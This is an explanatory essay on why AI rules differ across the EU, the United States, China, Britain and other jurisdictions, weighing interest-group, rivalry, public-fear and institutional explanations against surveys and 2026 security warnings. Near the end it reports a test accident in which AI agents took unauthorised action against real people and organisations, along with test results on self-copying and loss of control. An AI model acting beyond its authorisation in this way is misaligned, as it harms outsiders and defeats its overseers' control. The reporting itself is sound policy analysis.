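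| One jurisdiction's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | It is cheaper to sell one product everywhere, and other governments do not object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU rule |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules despite the cost | Rules on online content |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to remain fragmented across countries, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think many governments care so much about controlling AI that they would accept worse models rather than let another country set the rules. Some countries may still cooperate within blocs, for example if the United States and Europe align their rules and isolate China. They think broad international harmonisation would require a change such as a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

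In a shorter summary for ProMarket, they interpret President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which reversed several Biden administration safety measures, as a move towards fragmentation and the interests of American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* also describes the rules in the EU, China and the American states as incompatible.

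That seems too strong for frontier AI. The three American state laws share a template, and a developer can meet both them and the EU's stricter duties with the same model. So far, the rules look more like separate local rules with some harmonisation.

The model helps work out what companies and governments might do next, but its forecast for AI would be hard to prove wrong because almost any mixture of national rules and agreements would count as fragmentation with bursts of cooperation. The model alone also cannot show why a government did not regulate. Lancieri and colleagues say the harms may look small, enforcement may be too expensive, or companies may have captured the government.

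### Finding an interest after the fact

Besides the rules on blood donors, guns and speed limits, Wiener and Rogers cite measures against youth violence and the American ban on CFCs in spray cans as examples that have little to do with trade.

These examples count against trade rivalry as an explanation, but domestic interests may have played a part in some of them. Gun makers and gun owners' groups, for instance, may help explain why American gun laws are lax.

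The blood rule is harder for the whole view to explain. Blood banks were few and well organised, and they stood to lose donors under the rule. The patients it might protect were scattered, and most did not know they would need blood. Stigler's argument suggests that the blood banks should have been able to stop the rule, but the government adopted it anyway.

Wiener and Rogers consider an explanation based on interests, that the Red Cross wanted to keep out European blood so that it could charge hospitals more. They find this doubtful, because the Red Cross was resisting other safety rules at the time. The bigger problem is that interests could have explained either decision. We can say the government adopted the rule because the Red Cross wanted higher prices, but if it had rejected the rule, we could have said the Red Cross was protecting its supply of donors.

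To avoid this, researchers have to estimate who would gain or lose from a rule, and by how much, before looking at what the government did. Even then, they have to exclude the possibility that the government weighed those gains and losses honestly. The pesticide researchers partly did this by separating the effect of growers' comments from the effect of farmers' losses.

### What the view predicts for AI

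If well-organised groups shape AI rules, the rules should be unusually strict where AI competes with a powerful profession. For example, chatbots that give legal advice should face tighter limits than equally harmful chatbots in fields without a strong professional body. Limits that depend on how much harm the chatbots do would count against this prediction.

Peltzman's argument implies that AI rules would loosen when developers' profits fall, even if the danger and the cost of compliance stayed the same. If large developers use regulation against small competitors, we would expect them to oppose exemptions for small companies and support rules with high fixed costs.

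If the EU is using its AI Act to protect European companies, it would probably spare European developers from duties that it imposes on foreign developers of equally capable models. The Act's computing threshold applies regardless of nationality. If the EU raised the threshold just as a leading European model was about to cross it, without new evidence about risk, that would suggest protection. Protection would be a less plausible explanation if the model crossed the threshold and its developer had to meet the same duties as everyone else.

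If this view is right, rivalry will make governments reluctant to slow their own developers. After new evidence of danger, they will first choose measures that hurt their rivals more than themselves, such as limits on exports of advanced chips. They will accept burdensome duties for their own developers only if rivals do the same or the danger outweighs the loss of their lead. The prediction would fail if a leading AI state imposed such duties alone while its officials still considered the danger moderate and the lead very valuable.

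## The view that public fear and legal institutions decide

On this view, public fear determines which hazards politicians feel they must regulate, and institutions such as elections, legislatures and courts then determine how much of that fear turns into rules. A government might therefore impose costly duties on its own companies, even for a moderate danger, if voters were frightened and the political system made it hard to ignore them.

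### What makes people afraid

People tend to see flying as riskier than driving, although driving is more likely to kill them. Psychologists explain many such gaps with two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is strongest when a hazard could do severe harm suddenly. People also worry more about hazards that are new, that take years to show their effects, or that nobody can see or smell, such as carbon monoxide. Weber and Ancker (2010) report in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* that researchers have found much the same two factors in many countries, including France, Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union.

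People in different countries can still see the same hazard differently. Japanese students, probably because of the atomic bombings of 1945, thought of nuclear hazards as old and well known, while American students did not. Students in Hong Kong rated illegal drugs as more hazardous than Americans did, but they answered shortly after a public campaign about heroin.

Recent events matter because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the *availability heuristic*. It may explain why Canadians worried more about SARS, a lung disease that had broken out in Toronto, while Americans worried more about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

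Official failures can also spread fear from one hazard to another. Many Europeans thought their governments had mishandled mad cow disease, and this may have made them doubt official assurances about genetically modified food, although the two have no scientific connection. Wiener and Rogers are not convinced, because Americans supposedly distrust their government more than Europeans do, yet accepted the food. Distrust fits an earlier period better. Vogel (2003) notes in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* that when American rules were often stricter, Americans also trusted officials less than Europeans did. But in a study of Sweden, Spain, Britain and France that Weber and Ancker cite, trust was only fairly weakly related to perceived risk.

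### How much national fears differ

A country could be stricter because its people see a larger danger, or because they are less willing to accept the same level of danger. Weber and Ancker conclude that differences between countries come mainly from how large a danger people see.

Their best evidence is a 1998 study in which Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how risky some financial investments were and how much they would pay for them. The Chinese respondents saw the least risk and offered the most, while the Americans saw the most risk and offered the least. Once Weber and Hsee accounted for perceived risk, the national differences in what people would pay disappeared.

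They suspected that Chinese participants saw less risk because they could count on relatives to help if they lost money. To test this, they gave Chinese and American participants three choices between a safe option and a risky one. The Chinese took more risks than the Americans with their savings, but not when choosing a term paper topic or a painkiller, where relatives could not make up for a bad result. A nation's willingness to take one kind of risk may therefore be a poor guide to its willingness to take another, which fits the mixed pattern of European and American rules.

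However, this is thin evidence about regulation. Much of it concerns money rather than health or safety, and the main comparisons are between Chinese and American participants. Weber and Ancker say more research is needed before anyone can use such findings to explain European and American precaution. In 2002, Wiener and Rogers said there were too few data for any real claims, and called for surveys asking Europeans and Americans the same questions. Nuclear power was one of the few hazards with comparable data. Europeans and Americans were about equally afraid of it, so fear could not explain why their policies differed.

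National averages may also hide important differences within a country. In the United States, well-educated, conservative white men with high incomes see most risks as smaller than other people do. One researcher has suggested that professional and political groups may have more in common with similar groups abroad than with their compatriots. If so, a country's rules could depend more on which groups hold power than on how frightened its people are on average.

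### Vogel's three causes

Vogel combines fear with politics and law to explain why European rules became stricter than American ones around 1990, although the extent of this shift is disputed. The first cause he lists in his summary for The Regulatory Review is public demand. Alarms about unacceptable risks became louder and more frequent in Europe, while Americans became more satisfied with their existing rules. That satisfaction may partly result from the rules themselves, since Americans who had already won strict laws had less to ask for.

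The second cause is what political leaders wanted. Republican presidents such as Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush had signed major environmental laws, but from the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress strongly opposed new ones. European politicians on the right often kept supporting strict standards, and EU leaders saw common standards as part of building a single market. LSE's *Book review* (2012) objects that Vogel's chapter on air pollution does not explain why the American parties moved apart and underplays business lobbying. If lobbying helped to move the Republicans, industry interests partly explain the change.

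Vogel's third cause is the criteria for judging new rules. American officials increasingly had to show through formal risk assessment that a danger was real, which guards against regulating harmless things. After several scandals that they blamed on weak rules, Europeans adopted the precautionary principle to guard against leaving real dangers unregulated.

But the American criteria are much older than the supposed shift. In 1971 Nixon began a review of new regulations that required cost-benefit analysis. Dudley (2019) quotes an official who considered it the template for the next three administrations, though in practice it applied only to the EPA. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before regulating. *Reinventing the Regulatory State* explains that President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 then required an analysis of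 every major regulation and approval by a central office. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences published a guide that helped make risk assessment standard. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, notes that observers trace the presidential emphasis on cost-benefit analysis back to Jimmy Carter, who left office in 1981.

If these criteria had made American rules laxer, the effect should have appeared well before 1990. Vogel could answer that they took years to work, or that the change around 1990 was mostly in Europe. But weighing costs and benefits need not produce lax rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, one of Vogel's main examples of early American strictness, required such weighing. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also finds little evidence that cost-benefit requirements have deterred agencies from making rules. The court's demand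 for proof of a significant risk is a more plausible obstacle, but it too came ten years before 1990.

### Elections and legislatures

Suppose an environmental party wins 8 per cent of the vote in every district of a country with 100 seats in parliament. It gets eight seats under proportional representation, but probably none if each district elects only the candidate with the most votes. If two large parties have the other 92 seats, split evenly, either could govern with the environmental party's eight. The environmental party could then demand a ban on whatever its voters fear most in return for its support.

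A small party has to choose its demands, so its influence could produce strict rules on a few hazards rather than on everything. That partly answers the objection that voting systems are too general to explain why rules differ between hazards. But strict rules do not require small parties. Wiener and Rogers point out that the United States passed many strong environmental laws around 1970, when its environmental groups were just getting started.

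A divided government can block new laws even when many voters want them. An American bill normally needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and rival parties often control different parts of this process. In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a majority that will pass its bills.

But divided government also protects existing rules. According to Vogel, Republican attempts to weaken American health and environmental rules after the mid-1990s mostly failed, as did attempts by Democrats and campaigners to strengthen them much. Divided government therefore better explains why American rules changed little than why they were strict or lax to begin with. It also encouraged states to act on their own, and California and others adopted rules similar to the EU's while Congress was deadlocked.

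Meanwhile, the Single European Act of 1986 made it easier for the EU to pass environmental laws. Most had required the agreement of every member government, but the Act allowed a large majority to decide. The EU then passed more environmental laws between 1989 and 1991 than in the previous twenty years. This fits the timing of Vogel's shift much better than American cost-benefit analysis does. But the increase may exaggerate how much stricter Europe became, because some of the new EU laws may have replaced national ones.

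### Courts, liability and treaties

Liability law can partly replace a safety rule. Suppose a machine causes $10 million of injuries a year, and a guard that would prevent them costs $4 million. In a country where courts make the manufacturer pay for every injury, it will fit the guard without a rule. In a country where injured workers recover only 30 per cent of their losses, the manufacturer pays $3 million in damages and saves money by leaving the guard off, so that country has more need of a rule.

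This substitute fails when the harm is more than the company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. It has no financial reason to spend $200 million to prevent the accident, even if courts award full damages.

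Wiener and Rogers think liability may also help explain why the United States has resisted strong versions of the precautionary principle in treaties, since its negotiators may believe that lawsuits already protect the public.

American negotiators also have to worry that if a treaty includes a strict but vague promise to take precautions, citizens' groups may sue in American courts to enforce it. European governments can sign the same words with less fear of lawsuits, and European law's general principle of proportionality would moderate the promise. In the negotiations on the 1992 climate treaty, the United States first resisted a clause on precaution and then had the word "cost-effective" added to it.

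An American president may also be unable to get a treaty through the Senate. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but never submitted it for ratification. These obstacles make the United States look less precautionary in international talks than it is at home, so a country's stance on a treaty is a poor guide to its domestic rules.

### The dispute over legal traditions

Vogel and Wiener both reject the idea that deep-rooted traditions explain the differences between European and American rules. Morag-Levine (2014) argues in *The History of Precaution* that they dismissed this idea too quickly because they looked only at how early and how strictly governments regulate. Precaution can also mean that officials are allowed to regulate before they have proof of harm, whether or not they choose to.

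Morag-Levine sees an old divide between legal traditions over who decides whether a danger justifies interfering with someone's property. Judges have the last word in the common law tradition, which the United States inherited from England, while officials have more freedom to decide for themselves in the civil law tradition of continental Europe.

Two court cases illustrate the difference. In 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The workplace safety agency had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 on the assumption that no level was safe, but it had not shown that the old limit left a significant risk. In Europe, the drug company Pfizer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to people, but the court upheld the ban and said that officials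 could act on incomplete evidence.

Vogel replies to such arguments that "a variable cannot be explained by a constant". If American legal traditions have hardly changed, they cannot explain why American rules were often stricter in the 1970s and laxer later. Wiener objects that neither side is consistently stricter, so there is no general difference for a tradition to explain.

Vogel's reply is too quick, because a gap between two countries' rules can open even when neither country's legal tradition changes. Suppose courts in one country let regulators act once the chance of danger reaches 10 per cent, while courts in another require 40 per cent. If new studies raise the estimate for a chemical from 5 to 25 per cent, only the first country can ban it. But the second country can never be the stricter one in this example, so tradition alone cannot explain why the United States went further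 than Europe on donated blood.

Morag-Levine treats the strict American rules of the 1970s as an exception in a longer history. White phosphorus, once used in matches, caused a jaw disease in factory workers. Finland banned the matches in 1872, Denmark in 1874, France in 1897 and Britain in 1908, while the United States only imposed a heavy tax on them, in 1912. In 1906 Sweden had a toxic substances law that banned toys containing lead or mercury. These examples are not a random sample, and Morag-Levine says the subject needs more systematic research.

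Britain is another difficulty, since it has a common law system but regulates quite differently from the United States. Morag-Levine answers that Britain adopted more continental ideas during the nineteenth century and that its courts cannot strike down acts of Parliament. That is plausible, but it means a country's legal family is not enough to predict its rules. The argument is more convincing about how much freedom regulators have than about how strict they are, and Morag-Levine leaves open how closely the two are related.

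### Nine risks in one country

One way to separate institutions from other causes is to compare hazards within a single country, where the voting system and legal tradition are the same for all of them. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, in *The Government of Risk* (2001), did this for Britain. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* lists the nine cases:

- dangerous dogs outside the home
- radon, a radioactive gas, in homes
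- radon in workplaces
- benzene in outdoor air
- benzene in workplaces
- convicted paedophiles who might offend again
- traffic on local roads
- pesticide residues in food
- pesticide residues in drinking water

They considered market failure, public opinion and organised interests as explanations. *Market failure* means that people cannot easily find out about a risk or avoid it by themselves, so the state has to step in. For each hazard, they looked separately at how the state gathered information, set standards and changed people's behaviour.

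*Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) is an earlier study of four of these hazards: home radon, dogs, pesticide residues and outdoor benzene. It began with the assumption that the state does only as much as market failure requires. The state should therefore do little about radon in homes, because owners can buy a test, and more about benzene in the street, because nobody can choose what air to breathe there. Only dogs fitted the assumption, and not completely. The state sometimes did more than market failure required and sometimes less. Public opinion and well-organised interest groups both seemed to influence how much it did, in some cases in opposite directions.

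The book on all nine found no uniform British approach to risk, and concluded that the three pressures can have different effects on different parts of the same system. For example, a public scare might lead to a strict standard while an industry persuades the government to inspect rarely. The book also describes how officials organise their work to avoid blame, which gives them a reason to respond to public fear even when they do not share it.

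These results count against any explanation based only on national institutions, because Britain treated dogs and radon very differently under the same institutions. Institutions may still matter, since a comparison within one country cannot show how the same hazards would be treated under a different voting system or different courts.

### What fear predicts for AI

If public fear shapes AI rules, the strictest rules should cover harms that are easy to picture, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. Discrimination by hiring software should get less attention, because rejected applicants seldom know it happened. The American rules fit this prediction fairly well, but the EU's strict duties for hiring software do not.

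The timing of rules should be more revealing. If public fear and legal institutions decide, new rules should follow soon after a widely reported incident, cover that kind of harm, and come first in the country where it happened, even if the incident taught experts nothing new. A technical report that alarmed experts but got little press coverage should have almost no effect. If rules follow assessed risk instead, the report should lead to new rules, and an incident that taught experts nothing new should not.

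An AI catastrophe would be sudden, deadly and unfamiliar, which should make people dread it. But nobody can remember one, so people may think it less likely than it is. One would therefore expect weak public pressure until a frightening accident or near miss, and then a sudden demand for strict rules.

### What institutions predict for AI

Divided government should make it hard for Congress to pass a strict AI law, and equally hard to pass one that overrides the states. Most American rules should therefore come from states and from presidential orders, which a later president can reverse. The EU should pass laws more easily, and the first small party to make AI safety a condition of joining a government should be in a country with proportional representation.

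Where injured people can easily sue, we would expect fewer checks before a product goes on sale. The Californian and European rules on hiring software fit this pattern. If American lawmakers shielded AI developers from lawsuits, the need for advance rules would grow, as may have happened with blood banks. But liability is a poor substitute for rules on catastrophic risk, because no developer could pay for the damage. If governments understand this, European and American rules should differ less for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries.

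If Morag-Levine is right, American courts should be quicker than European ones to strike down AI rules that rest on uncertain evidence. American regulators would then favor duties that are easier to defend, such as publishing a safety plan, over orders to reduce a risk that nobody has measured.

These explanations were developed for democracies and fit China less well. Chinese voters cannot remove their government, and courts there are unlikely to overturn its main policies. Public anger may still matter if officials fear unrest, but Chinese officials have more freedom than those in democracies to choose which public fears to act on. China's AI rules are therefore likely to follow the leadership's worries more than the public's, and the government can probably tighten or loosen them quickly.

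## Whether AI rules line up with official assessments, public concern and industry size

One view predicts strict rules where governments see the most danger, another where the AI industry is small, and the third where voters are most afraid. We can check all three against the frontier AI rules in force or adopted by late 2026.

### What official bodies say about the worst risks

Governments' published assessments are more alike than their rules.

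Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-backed attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the British government's own tests of models released up to October 2025, in which the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent. Much stronger models have appeared since. China's assessment is similar. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, describes a leap in automated attacks that is changing the balance between attackers and defenders.

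American officials have access to much of the same evidence. Their testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked with the British institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test of a Chinese model.

Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The British institute found that non-experts' odds of writing workable instructions for a virus experiment were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. For example, if 20 per cent succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 per cent would succeed with AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the 2025 version of China's framework warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological,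 chemical and missile weapons.

Loss of control is more speculative. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control, but were getting better at some of the skills needed to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated this judgment in August and noted growing evidence of such skills. In British tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, although the institute had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. The preface to China's new framework warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads.

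China's official warnings are therefore about as strong as Britain's, but its binding rules do not single out these dangers. The framework is only guidance, although regulators can still use it to judge companies, according to a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026). The framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority, which may help explain why the warnings have not become law.

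The EU sets out its view mostly in its AI Act, which treats large-scale harm from the most capable models as serious enough to require special duties. The EU also nominated an adviser to Bengio and colleagues' report, as did China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea.

The American government's view of the danger is the hardest to establish. It declined to back the 2026 edition of that report, and it is not publishing the White House's framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The United States was one of two countries to vote against the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which 117 supported. But its stated objection, according to the American newspaper The Republic, was that the UN should not govern AI, which is little evidence of how large it thinks the danger is.

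These documents measure what models can do and describe what might go wrong, but none estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Two governments could therefore read the same test results and privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent. The second government's estimate of expected harm would then be 50 times the first's.

A government may not act on what its experts know, even when they are alarmed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both the United States and China, the bodies that know most about testing models often have no power to regulate them, and the regulators lack that expertise. Britain's institute is not a regulator either.

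### What the public wants

The best comparable data on public opinion come from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. They randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so that they could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

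Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent of the time. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two questions.

| Country | People surveyed | Support for regulating AI | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should be in charge | Level of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
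| United Kingdom | 2,029 | Highest group | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 2,012 | Highest group | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| China | 2,036 | Highest group | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | 2,010 | Middle group | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 2,066 | Middle group | Moderate | Companies, slightly | International |
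| South Africa | 2,026 | Lowest group | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
| India | 2,060 | Lowest group | Modest | No clear preference | International |

Americans supported regulation slightly more than Germans did, and both strongly preferred safety to innovation. If public opinion alone determined AI rules, US federal rules would be at least as strict as the EU's. China's rules match public opinion somewhat better, since Chinese people want regulation but do not clearly prefer safety to innovation.

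The survey is a limited test of frontier rules. Its questions covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not catastrophes caused by frontier models. It also didn't measure how much people care about their preferences. A voter may prefer strict AI rules but still choose a candidate because of taxes or health care, so politicians could safely ignore that preference.

Politicians may also underestimate how much the public cares about safety if they mostly hear from people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Such respondents favoured safety less strongly than everyone else.

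News coverage offers another way to compare what worries people. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 freely available English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find articles about AI's effects and to sort the harms into types.

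Social, economic and environmental harms received the most coverage overall, but they made up a much smaller share in Israel and India. In America, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harms. This split suggests that "public concern" may mean quite different things to the two American parties. The sample includes neither China nor any EU country, so it cannot help explain why their rules differ from America's.

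### Where the companies are

The ranking of national AI industries depends on how we measure them. The United States is far ahead in private investment. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it attracted $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. But these figures leave out government money, which is probably more important in China.

China looks much stronger if we count models. Bengio and colleagues list 12 language systems as examples of general-purpose AI. Five come from Chinese developers, three from American ones, and one each from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. The list isn't exhaustive, and counting models doesn't measure their quality. The count also goes by the parent company's nationality, so Google's Gemini is counted as American even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

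Model quality is a third measure. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones. When CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at China's frontier.

The United States and China have the largest AI industries by any of these measures. If strict rules mainly burden producers, these two countries should be the most reluctant to regulate.

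### Eight jurisdictions side by side

The table shows the three factors alongside the rules. The American states are the three with frontier laws, and "example models" refers to the list of 12.

| Jurisdiction | Frontier AI rules | Official assessment | Public preference for safety | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding duty to reduce risks, large fines | Law recognises large-scale harm | Strong (Germany) | 1 example model |
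| California, New York, Illinois | Binding safety plans and incident reports | Developers must assess their own models | Strong (whole country) | Part of the American industry |
| South Korea | Duties for very large models, small fines | Nominated adviser to international report | Not surveyed | 1 example model |
| China | General binding rules, voluntary frontier guidance | Warns of losing human control | Unclear | $9.3 billion, 5 example models |
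| United States (federal) | Voluntary testing | Tests models, keeps framework unpublished | Strong | $109.1 billion, 3 example models |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law | Extensive government testing | Strong | $4.5 billion, no example models |
| Japan | Guidance without penalties | Nominated adviser to international report | Not surveyed | No example models |
| India | Data protection law, AI governance still developing | Nominated adviser to international report | Modest | No example models |

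Suppose we predict that jurisdictions with small AI industries have binding rules written for frontier models, and that those with large industries do not. The prediction is right for the EU, South Korea, China and the US federal government. It is wrong for the three American states, which have such rules, and for Britain, Japan and India, which do not. Counting the three states as one case, the prediction is right in four of eight cases, which is no better than chance.

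Public opinion is a slightly better predictor. If we predict binding frontier rules wherever people strongly prefer safety, we are right about the EU, the American states, China and India, and wrong about the US federal government and Britain. But random guessing would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time.

Official assessments are too similar across countries to explain much of the differences in their rules by themselves. Britain is the hardest case to explain by assessments, public concern or industry size. It has no law on frontier AI, even though its government has tested frontier models more openly than almost any other, its public strongly prefers safety, and its own industry is fairly small. Its parliamentary system should also make such a law easier to pass than in the United States.

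The British government might still be weighing risks and costs honestly. The leading developers already have to follow the rules in the EU and California, so a British law might add little safety while discouraging companies from investing in Britain. The same reasoning could apply to Japan and India. On this reasoning, a country's best rule depends on what other countries have done, and a simple comparison of risk and industry size leaves that out.

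State and federal rules in the United States cover the same companies and models, so industry size cannot explain why California passed a binding law before the federal government asked for voluntary tests. The difference might be explained by the low cost of California's law, or by the fact that different parties controlled the two governments.

### Why eight cases are too few

The usual way to separate these influences is to measure how strongly each one is associated with strict rules while holding the others fixed, but eight cases are too few for this. Even a single factor's correlation with strictness would have to be above about 0.71 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) to be statistically significant by the usual test. With 50 cases, 0.28 would be enough.

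The more explanations we try, the more likely we are to find one that fits by luck. The EU has the strictest frontier rules of the eight. Imagine ten characteristics that have nothing to do with AI rules, each of which belongs to exactly one of the eight jurisdictions, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the EU, and so seems to explain its strictness perfectly, is

$$1 - \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.74$$

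Jurisdictions also tend to differ in several ways at once. The EU has a smaller AI industry than the United States, a different way of passing laws and different legal traditions, and any of these could explain its stricter rules. No place has both the EU's institutions and America's AI companies, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

The eight cases are also not really separate, because the three states used a common template for their laws, and the US federal government has the same companies and most of the same evidence as those states.

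### More cases: 50 states and 24 countries

Comparing American states is a better way to look for political causes. The states share a federal constitution, and a dangerous AI model would threaten people in each of them about equally. If some states legislate on AI far more than others, differences in risk are unlikely to be the main reason.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, studied 385 AI bills across all 50 states from January 2023 to October 2025. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome, whereas an ordinary regression gives each condition a separate weight. The conditions were the age of the population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how the state's voters lean.

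One study found that US states tended to have many AI bills if they combined a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, or high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations.

Three combinations went with few bills:

- a Republican-leaning electorate
- an older population and low income
- an older population and a Republican governor

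Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to write and carry out AI laws, while others have both but oppose regulation on principle.

The results differed by type of bill. Bills to protect individuals were most common in Democratic-leaning states with both high incomes and high poverty, such as California and New York. Bills to set up broader systems for governing AI were common in some wealthy states, including Colorado and Washington. Few states introduced many transparency bills, such as those on deepfakes and chatbots, and most that did were Democratic-leaning states with Republican governors.

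All three states with frontier laws are among the six that had both of the first combinations. If three states were picked at random from 50, the chance that all of them would be in this group is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{50}{3}} = \frac{20}{19{,}600} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the researchers identified the combinations partly from these same states' bills. It is still hard to put down to luck.

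General attitudes to regulation seem to influence AI legislation more than which AI dangers people read about. Right-leaning news outlets gave the most attention to malicious uses of AI, which are a large part of what the frontier laws cover. If coverage drove legislation, one might expect Republican states to have passed these laws first, but they did not.

However, the study counted the bills legislators introduced, passed or not, and did not measure how strict they were, so ten weak bills would count for more than one demanding law. It also left out the size of each state's AI industry and how worried its residents were, so party and income may partly reflect those factors. A state may also have good reason to do nothing about frontier AI, since its residents already get much of the benefit of California's law.

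There is less evidence comparing countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study with contributors from many countries, scored 24 countries on how prepared they were to govern frontier AI at the end of August 2026. Its 22 indicators included laws, institutions, testing and incident reporting.

High-income countries were better prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries did about as well as poorer ones but had different weaknesses. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for controlling how companies deploy risky systems.

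This supports the idea that a government, like an American state, needs money and expertise to regulate AI well. But governments with both do not always adopt strict rules. Britain and Japan are rich countries with capable officials, and neither imposes binding duties on frontier developers. Wealth may explain why some governments could not adopt strict rules, but it explains much less about why others chose not to.

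## How governments responded to the same AI security warnings in 2026

Between April and December 2026, tests and accidents showed that AI models could break into computer networks without human help. Several governments learned this at about the same time, so this is the closest AI policy has come to a common shock.

### What each explanation predicts

If governments base AI rules on the risks and costs they each face, the warnings should have led all of them to tighten those rules. The new measures should have restricted dangerous uses regardless of the user's nationality, and ended only when the danger or the cost changed.

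If industry interests and rivalry decide, governments with leading developers should have kept the best models available at home while restricting them abroad.

If public fear and legal institutions determine national AI rules, accidents should have had more effect than technical reports, and officials should have used the powers they already had. A president with wide security powers could act within weeks, while a government with no law on AI models could only give advice.

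A ban on exporting a model could fit all of these predictions. To tell them apart, we need to know whom the ban covered, when it began and why it ended.

### Eight months of warnings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate is wide, from about 7 to 65 per cent.

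But The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, and that AISI attributed the new ability to general improvements in AI rather than anything specific to Mythos.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). AISI also had an accident during a routine test, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. In April, people had told the model to attack a practice network, but nobody had authorised these agents to act against outsiders, so the accident was also evidence about loss of control.

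On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder network that took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, broke into it in all 12 attempts, so the lower end of the same confidence interval is about 74 per cent. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". However, the model had its safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start.

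Evidence of harm came later than evidence that AI models could cause it. In late September, Martin reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, notes that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap, openly available models.

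### The American release controls

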